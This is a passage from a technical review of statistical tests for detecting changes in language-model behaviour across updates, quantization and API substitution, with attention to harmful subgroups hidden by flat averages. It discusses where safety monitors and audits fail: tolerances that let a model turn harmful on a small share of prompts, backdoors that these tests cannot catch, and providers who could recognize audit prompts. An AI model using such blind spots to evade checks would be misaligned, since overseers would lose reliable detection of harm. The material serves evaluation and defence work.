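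Correction raises the number of responses needed. Suppose the evaluator compares B with C using Fisher's exact test, which gives each item a p-value from its counts of harmful and safe responses. With five responses per condition, the most extreme result (five harmful responses against none) has a p-value of 0.008. The procedure can flag items with this result only if there are at least 32 of them. Only about 24 of the 40 changed items produce it, so the procedure usually flags nothing. With ten responses per condition, it flags about 39 of the 40. Two responses per condition are enough to show that something changed, but identifying the changed items takes several times as many.

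Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used this combination on a larger scale, for companies that have to switch to a newer model when a provider retires an old one. They collected 50 responses per question from each of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The 900 questions came from SuperGPQA, which tests graduate-level knowledge, Omni-MATH, which tests olympiad mathematics, and IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. A question counted as changed if the difference was significant under Fisher's test after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and the share of correct responses had moved by at least 20 percentage points.

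| Update | Benchmark | Change in mean accuracy (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

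The direct update from GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol also moved items both ways on all three benchmarks. Across the nine comparisons, there were 255 reliable improvements and 202 reliable deteriorations. When some items have changed, the correction allows about 5% of the flagged items to be false alarms, or some 20 of the 457. Xu and Wu's conclusion that every flagged item lies above the noise floor is therefore slightly too strong. They base it on shuffling the responses within each question, which produced no false changes in at least 95% of shuffles, but the correction is designed to flag almost nothing when no item has changed.

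Other tests would probably show fewer changes than Xu and Wu found, because they chose benchmarks on which the models answered many questions inconsistently. The study's percentages also depend on the scoring rule. On IFBench, nearly all of the 3.9-point drop disappeared when the scorer ignored superficial formatting. A safety evaluator could have the same problem if a new model version words its refusals differently and the judge counts the new wording as a change in behaviour.

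Both studies also checked how well one response per item identifies the changed items. In Xu and Wu's data, comparing one response from each model produced 396 flips, and 43% of these were on questions without a reliable change. The comparison also missed 232 of the 457 reliable changes. For the Llama update, Cacioli found that 25% of the flips at temperature zero were on items without a reliable change and that 42% of the reliably changed items didn't flip.

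Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether signals available while a model is running can predict which items will get worse after an update. These signals included the model's confidence in an answer and the difference between the old and new versions' output probabilities. Across six updates of open-weight models and six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, no signal was best in every case. On MMLU-Pro questions that the old version had answered correctly, low confidence in the new version ranked an item that got worse above an unchanged one 82% to 85% of the time (guessing would achieve 50%). Without the answer key to pick out those questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%.

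Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This raised accuracy by 1.8 points in the best of the three cases they describe, but it helps only when it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. Each version answered each question only once, so some of the deteriorations they tried to predict must have happened by chance. Low confidence would predict those too, because an uncertain model's answers vary more even when the model hasn't changed. Like the two studies of reliable change, this one measured only correctness, and whether a model's confidence would predict new harmful responses is an open question.

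### Showing that the mean did not move

A developer who changes a model often wants to claim that nothing got worse. A non-significant McNemar test doesn't support this claim. *Equivalence testing* instead takes as its null hypothesis that the true difference is at least as large as a margin the evaluator chose in advance, say two percentage points. If two one-sided tests reject both a rise of two points or more and a fall of two points or more, the means are equivalent within the margin. In practice, the evaluator checks that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

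Two scores can differ by a statistically significant amount and still be close enough to count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found that four models scored significantly differently in the two languages on 900 matched puzzles. None of the differences exceeded 4.8 points, so each model's two scores were equivalent within the declared margin of ten.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) calculates how many items such a claim needs. If a share *d* of the items flips and the margin is *m*, the number is

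$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\, d}{m^2}.$$

More flips therefore require more items, even when the flips cancel out exactly. For MMLU, where compression typically flips 14% of the answers, a two-point margin requires 2,164 items. Singh says this gives an 80% probability of success if the true difference is zero, but the formula accounts for chance results beyond only one end of the margin. Counting both ends lowers the probability to about 60%, and reaching 80% would require about 3,000 items (replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula).

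Published claims rarely come close to this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none stated a margin in advance. In 1,707 comparisons built from public results, the median share of flipped answers was about five times the median change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 of these comparisons, but 128 of those still differed in which questions the model got right. The data didn't include a noise floor for each comparison, so some of these differences could be harmless.

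Kaya applied McNemar's test and an equivalence test with a five-point margin to safety. McNemar's test detected two shifts in the 4-bit copies. When the start of a compliant reply was filled in, Qwen 2.5 3B's harm rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, with 68 prompts flipping towards harm and 33 away from it. On 400 jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) with nothing filled in, Llama 3.2 3B complied 10.3 points less often. In the filled-in setting, Llama passed the equivalence test, with a 90% interval from −3.0 to +3.0 points, despite many flips in both directions.

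An evaluation of 670 items in the same proportions as B and C would also have about an 80% chance of passing at a five-point margin, even though 67 of the items had gone from almost always safe to almost always harmful.

Equivalent quality is even weaker evidence, because the mean harm rate may still have changed. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared quality and refusals across 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Comparing average refusal rates would have revealed these drops, since increases on other requests did not cancel them out.

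## How do tests of whole output distributions work, and what do they miss?

An evaluator can compare the whole distribution of a model's outputs under two conditions, rather than just the averages. A *two-sample test* takes a sample from each condition and tests whether both could come from the same distribution. If the evaluator pools harm labels from all items, this test can't find subgroups that a test of means would miss, because the mean of a yes-or-no label determines its whole distribution. If 10% of the labels are "harmful", the other 90% must be "safe", and conditions A, B and C from the running example all produce exactly this distribution.

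The test needs richer data, which can be graded severity scores, item harm rates estimated from repeated responses, or the text of the responses.

### Three ways to measure the distance

Most of these tests compute a distance between the two samples and then shuffle the condition labels to see how large a distance chance alone produces. Suppose an old and a new version of a model each give ten responses, and a judge scores their severity from 0 to 1:

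| Version | Responses scored 0 | Responses scored 0.25 | Responses scored 1 | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| New | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |

Let *F*(*t*) be the share of old scores that are *t* or lower, and *G*(*t*) the same share for the new scores. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic* is the largest gap between the two:

$$D = \max_t |F(t)-G(t)| .$$

Between 0 and 0.25, *F* is 0.2 and *G* is 0.8. From 0.25 up to 1, *F* is 1 and *G* is still 0.8. The largest gap is therefore 0.6. In a safety evaluation, *D* is the largest change in the harm rate across all possible cut-offs for counting a score as harmful. The harm rate falls from 80% to 20% if every score above 0 counts as harmful, but rises from 0% to 20% if only scores of 0.75 or more count.

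The *Wasserstein distance* adds up the gaps over the whole scale:

$$W = \int_0^1 |F(t)-G(t)|\,dt = 0.25\times 0.6 + 0.75\times 0.2 = 0.30 .$$

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the scores have to move to turn one sample into the other. Here six scores fall by 0.25 and two rise by 0.75, for a total of 3.0, or 0.30 per response. Unlike *D*, it depends on how far the scores move, so it gives more weight to a jump from 0.25 to 1 than to a drop from 0.25 to 0.

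Shuffling the twenty responses produces a *D* of at least 0.6 in 2.3% of all possible splits and a *W* of at least 0.30 in 1.5%. If the responses are independent, both tests therefore reject at the usual 5% level, although the means are identical.

The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) also works on text. It requires a *kernel*, a function *k* that scores how similar two responses are. If *X* and *X*′ are two responses from one condition, and *Y* and *Y*′ are two from the other, then

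$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y) .$$

The kernel test statistic is large when responses are more similar to others from their own condition than to those from the other condition. For any kernel, on pooled yes-or-no labels, it equals a constant times the squared difference between the two conditions' means.

An evaluator can also compute *D* and *W* on item harm rates. Between A and B, *D* is 0.90 and *W* is 0.16. In practice the evaluator has to estimate these rates, and both conditions then need the same number of responses per item. In condition A, the estimated rates would all be 0 or 1 with one response per item, but mostly 0, 0.1 or 0.2 with ten. The two histograms would differ even though the true rates were the same.

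### Unequal variances

A simpler method compares only the variances. Boileau, Zaki and colleagues developed it for clinical trials in *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection* (2025). They were motivated by two trials of cooling unconscious patients to different temperatures after cardiac arrest. Neither trial found a significant average difference in survival, but some clinicians suspect that the best temperature depends on how severe the brain injury is and how long the brain went without blood flow. The usual test compares patients by those features, which is impossible if nobody recorded them reliably.

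Variances can help because adding the same amount to every outcome leaves the spread unchanged. If the spread does change, the effect can't have been the same for everyone, and the analyst can establish this without knowing which feature was responsible. For item harm rates, let *p* be an item's rate under the first condition and δ its change. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(p+\delta) = \operatorname{Var}(p) + \operatorname{Var}(\delta) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(p,\delta) .$$

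If every item changes by the same amount, the last two terms are zero. The variance rises from 0 in A to 0.0729 in B, so the change must have been uneven. We can detect this without labels for the phishing items. In the example with ten severity scores, the standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

An unchanged variance does not show that a change was even, because an uneven change can also leave the variance the same. From B to C, Var(δ) is 0.162 and the covariance term is −0.162, so they cancel. Boileau and colleagues expect such cancellations to be uncommon. That may be true in medicine, but safety training targets the items with the highest harm rates, which makes the covariance negative. If new failures appear elsewhere, the variance could easily stay about the same.

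Their method is for continuous outcomes and doesn't help with pooled harm labels, because the mean of those labels fixes their variance at *m*(1 − *m*). In one of their simulations, even the best-performing estimators needed at least 1,000 observations for their confidence intervals to reach the intended accuracy.

### Testing the responses to one prompt

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare the meaning of responses without a judge. Their method, *distribution-based perturbation analysis*, tests whether a change to a prompt or a model alters the distribution of responses to one prompt. The null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical. The procedure has four steps:

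1. Sample *k* responses under each condition.
2. Convert each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar two responses are by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Collect the similarities among the original responses and, separately, those between original and changed responses.
3. Measure how far apart these two collections are with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 for identical distributions and largest for distributions that don't overlap.
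4. Shuffle all 2*k* responses between the conditions many times and repeat steps 2 and 3. With *R* shuffles, the p-value is one plus the number of shuffles that reach the observed divergence, divided by *R* + 1.

The method needs only the text of the responses and an embedding model. If the two distributions are identical, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. This guarantee depends on shuffling the responses rather than the similarities between them. Twenty responses per condition give 400 similarities across the conditions, but each response contributes to 20 of them, so they aren't independent. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), which presented the first version of the method, assumed that the similarities could be shuffled.

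Rauba and colleagues tried the method on a healthcare question by adding role instructions such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". Across GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the responses changed significantly in none of the eight comparisons with a medical role and in five of the eight with other roles. Smaller models showed no such pattern. Gemma 2 9B changed significantly under three of the four medical roles and none of the others. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust. The method was also less sensitive on long prompts, and detected no significant change for any role at 800 or 900 tokens.

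To use the permutation test on 200 items, an evaluator has to run 200 tests, and the Bonferroni correction for that many tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.00025. Five responses per condition can't realistically reach that threshold, because ten responses can be split into two groups of five in only 252 ways. Ten per condition are enough in principle, but each item then needs at least 3,999 shuffles. The shuffles take little computation because they reuse the same responses, but the evaluator still has to generate 4,000 responses.

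### Testing whether a model is still the same

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) combines all the prompts in one test. It is meant for customers who pay to send prompts to a hosted model through an API and can't see whether the provider has compressed, fine-tuned or replaced the model. The null hypothesis is that the API and a reference version of the model have the same distribution of responses to every prompt. This is stricter than the hypothesis that no item's harm rate changed, because the wording of responses can change while the harm rate stays the same.

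The test needs samples from both versions but no access to the weights of the one under audit. It computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a kernel that counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. This kernel is derived from Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences differ. To get a p-value, the analyst either draws more samples from the reference or shuffles the existing ones. Both methods are meant to limit false alarms to 5%.

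In simulations with 25 prompts, ten responses per prompt and up to 50 tokens per response, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It was much weaker at telling a 16-bit copy from the 32-bit original. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test to audit 31 versions of Llama models hosted by commercial providers, at a cost of less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

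Their kernel has a property that matters for hidden subgroups. It sets the similarity of two responses to zero unless they answer the same prompt, so the MMD becomes an average of separate comparisons, one per prompt. Suppose an evaluator uses this structure on harm labels, with a similarity of 1 for two equal labels and 0 for two different ones. Then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-q_i)^2 ,$$

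where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are item *i*'s harm rates under the two conditions. Apart from the factor 2/*N*, this is the excess of flips over the noise floor in a paired comparison. The true distances in the running example are:

| Comparison | Any distance, pooled labels | *D*, item harm rates | *W*, item harm rates | MMD², labels matched by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
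| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

*D* and *W* compare only the histograms of item harm rates, which are identical for B and C. Matching the labels by prompt separates B from C, and the distance between them is larger than the distance between A and B.

Later methods made this kind of audit cheaper. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses a single API response per prompt and ranks it among responses that the auditor generates with a local copy of the model, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025). If the API serves the same model, every rank is equally likely. The prompts resemble ordinary traffic, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognize an audit and send its prompts to the real model. *API-TAIL* (2026) also uses one response per prompt but scores it directly under the claimed model, so the auditor doesn't have to generate reference responses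 for each prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses only one output token on a fixed short prompt, but it needs the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens, which many APIs don't provide.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect model changes using only the output token. They look for inputs on which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely output, by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Even at temperature zero, either token can appear on such inputs, and a tiny change to the model shifts how often each one appears. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable black-box methods, and they ran it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

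Such monitoring is needed. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. But these methods all test whether the model or its output distribution has changed, not whether it has become more harmful. For example, a nearly tied first token on a random input has no obvious connection with phishing or self-harm.

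### Testing continuously and with a tolerance

Someone monitoring a released model wants to check results as they arrive and stop when there is enough evidence. With an ordinary test, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this for a common monitoring method that repeats a test at the 5% level after every observation. When there was no drift, the method still raised false alarms in 75% of the data streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

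Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid the problem by treating the test as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The auditor runs the same prompts through the old and the new model, and a scoring function rates each response between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity. The null hypothesis allows a tolerance ε: the distributions of old and new scores are no more than ε apart. The test works as follows:

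1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Run a prompt through both models and score the responses. Call the old model's score *b* and the new model's *b*′.
3. Use a small neural network φ, trained only on earlier rounds, to turn each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5.
4. Multiply the wealth by (1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)) / e^ε.
5. If the wealth has reached 20, reject the null hypothesis. Otherwise, retrain the network on all rounds so far and continue with the next prompt.

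The distance in the null hypothesis is the largest average difference between φ(*b*) and φ(*b*′) that any permitted network could achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator in step 4 is at most 1 + ε on average. Since e^ε is never smaller than 1 + ε, the wealth doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, however often the auditor looks. If the models do differ by more than ε, the network can learn which scores have become more common, and the wealth grows. At an average growth of 1% per prompt, it reaches 20 after about 300 prompts.

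Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on toxic text, saving ten versions of each. With a tolerance of zero and up to 2,000 prompts per test, they detected even the versions closest to the original Llama 3 in almost 80% of tests. When they compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks, and at low tolerances the test detected all five versions every time. The version that had changed most, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than one deliberately trained to refuse less.

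Mean toxicity rose along with the distances in these experiments, so a test of means might have found the same changes. In principle, the network-based test can also detect a change when the means are equal. In the example with ten severity scores, the network could learn to assign a high value to 0.25 and a low value to 0 and 1. But it can't distinguish B from C, because it receives the scores without item labels. Richter and colleagues say the test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a specific trigger.

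The tolerance can hide a subgroup. If only a share *s* of the responses change, the distance can't exceed *s*, even if every one of those responses goes from harmless to as harmful as possible. The highest tolerance that Richter and colleagues tried was 0.076, at which a model could become maximally toxic on 7% of prompts and the null hypothesis would still be true. They chose their tolerances by measuring the distances produced by familiar changes, such as different sampling settings for the same model (a distance of 0.0038). This is a sensible way to calibrate the test for ordinary variation, but it doesn't guarantee that a tolerated change is harmless.

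The test also requires the old model to remain available. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues replace it with a fixed set of earlier observations. Their monitor learns from past data which features seem to have changed, then compares each new observation with the stored set's average on those features. In one variant, a language model proposes features that people can read. Unlike Richter's guarantee, theirs concerns the average time until a false alarm, which can be set to at least 1,000 observations, for example. A monitor that runs forever will therefore eventually raise a false alarm. The guarantee holds only as the stored set grows, but 30 stored observations were enough in their experiments. On three real datasets, including one from software that writes up medical consultations, monitors that learned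 what to look for detected changes faster than fixed ones. A change in what users ask can also set off an alarm, because the monitors track all the data passing through the system.

### When a detected change matters for safety

A rejection from any of these tests may reflect a change in style. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on programming data and then had it continue Wikipedia articles. After 42 training steps, their test already detected the change more than half the time. That sensitivity is useful for checking whether a provider serves the promised model, but it is closer to a nuisance for a safety evaluator, because almost any update would lead to a rejection, including one that only rephrases refusals.

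Comparing scores or meanings instead of exact wording removes some of these irrelevant differences, but the result then depends on the chosen representation. Rauba and colleagues repeated their experiment with four embedding models. With OpenAI's ada-002, none of the four medical roles changed the responses significantly, but with each of the other three, all four medical roles and the four other roles did. The results also varied with the distance used. The Jensen–Shannon divergence flagged two of the eight roles, the Wasserstein distance three, and the energy distance all eight. These results contradict Rauba and colleagues' description of the significance decisions as consistent across distances. Their finding that the larger models are stable under medical roles seems to depend on the embedding and distance they used.

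No kernel avoids this trade-off entirely. Gao and colleagues point out that some kernels can detect any difference, given enough data. One of them counts only exact matches between responses, and a small sample of long responses may contain none. At the other extreme, a kernel that records only whether a response passed a check reduces the comparison to success rates. Zhou and colleagues argue that learning the relevant features during monitoring eases the choice between a narrow, sensitive measure and a broad, weak one. That helps if the change affects enough observations to learn from, but a change confined to a small subgroup may not.

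Large samples create the opposite problem, because they make trivial differences statistically significant. With about 1.4 million responses per condition, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the harm rate from 10.0% to 10.1%. A tolerance prevents such rejections but, as shown above, it can also cause the test to miss a serious change in a small subgroup. Reporting the size of the distance with the p-value is better than reporting the p-value alone, but the distance doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, 90 mild and 10 grave harms become 50 of each. The *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each outcome's share, is 0.04, and it would also be 0.04 if the change were reversed.

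Garcia-Lorite and Merino account for the direction of a change by assigning a severity to each outcome and comparing expected losses as well as distances. They also propose measuring a safeguard by the relative reduction in the probability of undesirable outcomes. In a deliberately harmless demonstration, they asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the best album ever at a temperature of 0.8, and it named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of 50 runs. When the prompt said that the user disliked the album, the share fell to zero, a reduction of 100%. At higher temperatures, 4% of the responses still named it.

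Before running these tests, someone has to decide which outcome each response belongs to. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked the same model to classify a borrower's risk, some responses began with the wrong category and corrected it a few lines later. The model made errors on that prompt if only the first answer counted, but was always right if the whole response counted. A safety judge has to make the same decision when a response opens with a refusal and then gives the requested instructions.

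Another option is to test only for harmful changes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes one such method, Sequential Harmful Shift Detection, which detects only shifts that degrade performance. This avoids alarms over changes in style, but if an evaluator applies the method to an average, it will again miss harms that are offset by improvements elsewhere.

Evaluators can also calibrate a test against changes whose harmfulness they already know. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by fine-tuning two models on medical advice and varying the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. The models became much more likely to comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmful advice than after fine-tuning on correct advice. The paper also compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should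 produce a reading of zero. An evaluator can then tell whether a new reading is closer to noise or to a known dangerous change. But the scale applies to changes like the ones used to build it, and a model that became dangerous on only a few subjects might still produce a low reading.

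## How is the subgroup behind a shift found and described?

A rejected null hypothesis tells an evaluator that something changed between two conditions, but not what. From condition B to condition C, the useful finding would be that the phishing items became safe and the self-harm items became dangerous. Four kinds of method can lead to a description like that:

| Method | What it needs | Typical failure |
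|---|---|---|
| Known labels | a label for every item, such as its harm category or language | the subgroup cuts across the labels |
| Subgroup scanning | measurable features of every item, such as an embedding of its text | the features don't capture the subgroup, or it contains too few items |
| Latent class models | repeated responses to every item | the model divides a smooth spread of harm rates into classes that don't exist |
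| Descriptions written by a language model | the text of the responses | the description helps to tell the conditions apart but misstates the difference |

### Testing known labels

If the items have labels, the evaluator can compute the change in harm rate for each label and test whether the changes differ. Statisticians call such a difference an *interaction* between label and condition. From B to C, the harm rate falls by 0.90 for phishing, rises by 0.90 for self-harm and stays the same for the other labels.

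To check whether an effect differs between subgroups, *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, which discusses clinical trials, recommends a single interaction test, planned in advance, that includes every subject. A common mistake is to test each category separately and conclude that one with a significant change must have changed more than one without. The paper also warns that interactions are hard to detect without a large sample. If two categories each contain half the items and have similar harm rates, the difference between their changes has twice the standard error of the overall change, so detecting an interaction takes about four times as many items as detecting an overall change of the same size.

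Labels are useless if they cut across the subgroup. If half of the phishing items and half of the self-harm items are in English and the rest are in French, the harm rate in each language stays the same from B to C.

Language can be the right label for other models, though. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran 315 harmful prompts in ten languages on 61 model configurations, with ten responses per prompt and language. Their statistical model has separate terms for a model's general safety, a prompt's difficulty and a language's difficulty. Two interaction terms describe how much a given model's safety changes in a language and how much harder a given prompt becomes in it. Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest harm rate in English, although earlier work suggested that models would be least safe in languages with little training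 text. The pattern is less widespread than that count suggests, because 20 of the 22 configurations come from five models, each run with four sampling settings. Averaged over its configurations, xAI's Grok gave harmful responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

### Matching on the overall level

A prompt shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if it is unusually dangerous in one language even after accounting for the overall effects of the model and the language. The term comes from educational testing, where a question shows DIF if equally able students from two groups answer it correctly at different rates.

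A difference in raw pass rates between two groups of models may only reflect how many good models each group has. Suppose eight of one developer's ten models are good at refusing and two are poor, while another developer has two good ones and eight poor ones. If good models pass an item 90% of the time and poor ones 40%, the first developer's pass rate is 80% and the second's is 50%, even though equally good models from the two developers do equally well. The *Mantel–Haenszel test* accounts for this by sorting models into bands of similar overall ability, comparing the groups within each band and combining the results.

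The same idea applies to two conditions of one model, with repeated responses in place of different test-takers. If the average score is the same in both conditions, they already match on overall level, so every item whose harm rate changed shows DIF.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for DIF in HarmBench using published results for 81 models from the HELM Safety leaderboard. The 398 items were 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests embedded in a longer scenario and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A response passed only if two judge models both gave it a perfect score. The researchers mainly compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, within three ability bands. To set a threshold for flagging items, they simulated 5,000 tables of results without DIF and chose the value that the largest statistic exceeded in only 5% of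 the tables. As a check, they repeated the analysis with a logistic regression that used each model's estimated ability instead of a band.

| Models matched on | OpenAI and Anthropic, Mantel–Haenszel | OpenAI and Anthropic, logistic | Closed and open models, either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall ability | 13 items flagged | 17 | 0 |
| Ability on the same type of item | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Ability in the same harm domain | 2 | 5 | 0 |

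Closed models scored 0.776 on average and open models 0.507, but no item differed significantly between the two groups once the tests had matched the models.

The flags may have dropped from 13 to 1 because the overall score mixes different behaviours. Whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorized in training, so two models can have the same overall score but differ on the copyright items. Stewart and colleagues don't conclude that the developers' models behave alike, because matching on a narrow set of items can hide a real difference. This is a serious problem when looking for a hidden subgroup, because if one developer's models did equally badly on all 100 copyright items, matching on copyright ability would remove every flag. An evaluator should therefore match on the overall level first and treat flags that disappear under narrower matching as a sign that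 a whole category may differ. The flags are uncertain, since there were only 32 models and those from one developer share much of their training.

Researchers disagree about whether one overall level is enough to describe a model's safety. Zhang and colleagues found one dominant dimension in their multilingual data. On HarmBench, separate abilities for the three types of item predicted unseen results better than a single ability, and some of that advantage remained without the copyright items. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) needed three factors (refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm) to explain most of the differences between 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Matching on a single number makes less sense as the items become more varied.

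The overall level also depends on which items the evaluator assumes to be stable, called *anchors*. From A to B, the phishing items rise by 0.81, or by 0.90 if the other 180 items, which fall slightly, are the anchors. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across translations of mathematics and knowledge tests. They traced much of the instability between translations to particular items rather than whole languages.

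### Why the largest shift looks too large

Comparing many categories and reporting the one that changed most exaggerates its change, even when the overall average is flat. Suppose the 200 items fall into 20 categories of ten, every item has a harm rate of 0.10 under both conditions, and the evaluator samples one response per item each time. The observed change in a category then has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. The largest rise in any category will be about 25 points on average, although the true harm rates have not changed.

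Suppose one category really does rise from 0.10 to 0.30. The largest observed rise will average about 30 points, but it will be in the category that changed only about 40% of the time. If the evaluator runs the chosen category again, its rise will average about 8 points (40% of the true 20-point rise).

Geneticists call this the *winner's curse*, and medical statisticians run into it when they select the patients who seem to benefit most from a drug. *Point estimation following two‐stage adaptive threshold enrichment clinical trials* found that the resulting bias can be substantial.

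As in two-stage sampling, the remedy is to choose the subgroup with one part of the data and measure it with another, so that luck in the choice doesn't bias the estimate. Splitting the responses to each item is enough if the claim concerns only those items. To claim that the model has become dangerous on phishing requests in general, the evaluator must split the items themselves and measure the model on phishing items that weren't used to choose the subgroup. *Illustrating, Quantifying, and Correcting for Bias in Post-hoc Analysis*, a genetics paper, notes that splitting reduces power because only part of the data is available for the test.

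### Scanning for a subgroup

In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) build this split into SHIFT, a method that searches for subgroups without category labels. They developed it for predictive models, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital, not for language models. SHIFT is meant for cases where a model has similar overall accuracy in two hospitals, such as 85% and 83%, but is much less accurate for some group of patients in the second.

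SHIFT has two stages. The first asks where performance got worse and separates two causes. In a *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, for instance because the second hospital has sicker patients. In an *outcome shift*, the same inputs lead to different outcomes. The user chooses a tolerance τ and a minimum subgroup size ε. Let $Z_0(x)$ and $Z_1(x)$ be the model's average error on inputs with features *x* before and after the move. For an outcome shift, the null hypothesis is that every subgroup *S* of at least the minimum size satisfies

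$$\mathbb{E}_1[\,Z_1(X)-Z_0(X)\mid X\in S\,]\le\tau ,$$

where the average is over the new data. To test it, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Split the data from both settings into two parts.
2. On the first part, train models that predict the old and new error rates from the features.
3. Mark all inputs whose predicted error rises by more than τ. These form the candidate subgroup.
4. On the second part, test whether the candidate's error really rises by more than τ.

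If the first stage rejects its null hypothesis, SHIFT tests which features explain the deterioration. The null hypothesis in this second stage is that one feature, or a small set of them, explains the change to within τ. SHIFT lists every explanation it cannot reject, so with little data it may list many wrong ones.

In one simulation, the outcomes changed for 7.8% of the data, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.5 points. SHIFT detected the change in 56% of runs, compared with 26% for one kernel test and 6% for another based on the maximum mean discrepancy.

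The main case studies involved larger shifts. A model trained to predict public health insurance in Nebraska lost 13.7 points of accuracy in Louisiana, and 19.4 points in a subgroup containing half the people. A hospital readmission model lost 6.1 points at a second hospital, and 15.4 points among 42% of the patients. The second stage pointed to the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals recorded differently. After Singh and colleagues corrected this, the covariate shift was no longer significant. An experiment with a classifier of toxic comments is closer to the case of a hidden subgroup. Accuracy was only 1.3 points lower on comments that mentioned women than on the rest, but SHIFT found evidence of a subgroup with a drop of more than 5 points. SHIFT used only numerical embeddings of the comments, so a language model and human reviewers had to read the comments in the subgroup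 to learn that they contained more discussion of politics, race and identity.

To use SHIFT on a safety evaluation, an evaluator could replace prediction errors with harm labels. Covariate shift isn't an issue, because both conditions use the same items. SHIFT tests only for deterioration, so improvements elsewhere can't hide a decline in one subgroup. The main obstacle is the small number of items. Singh and colleagues recommend subgroups of at least 100 data points, which is half of a 200-item test. Splitting the test would leave only about ten self-harm items for learning how to identify the subgroup. That might be enough for a subject as distinctive as self-harm, but probably not for a subtler subgroup.

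### Latent classes

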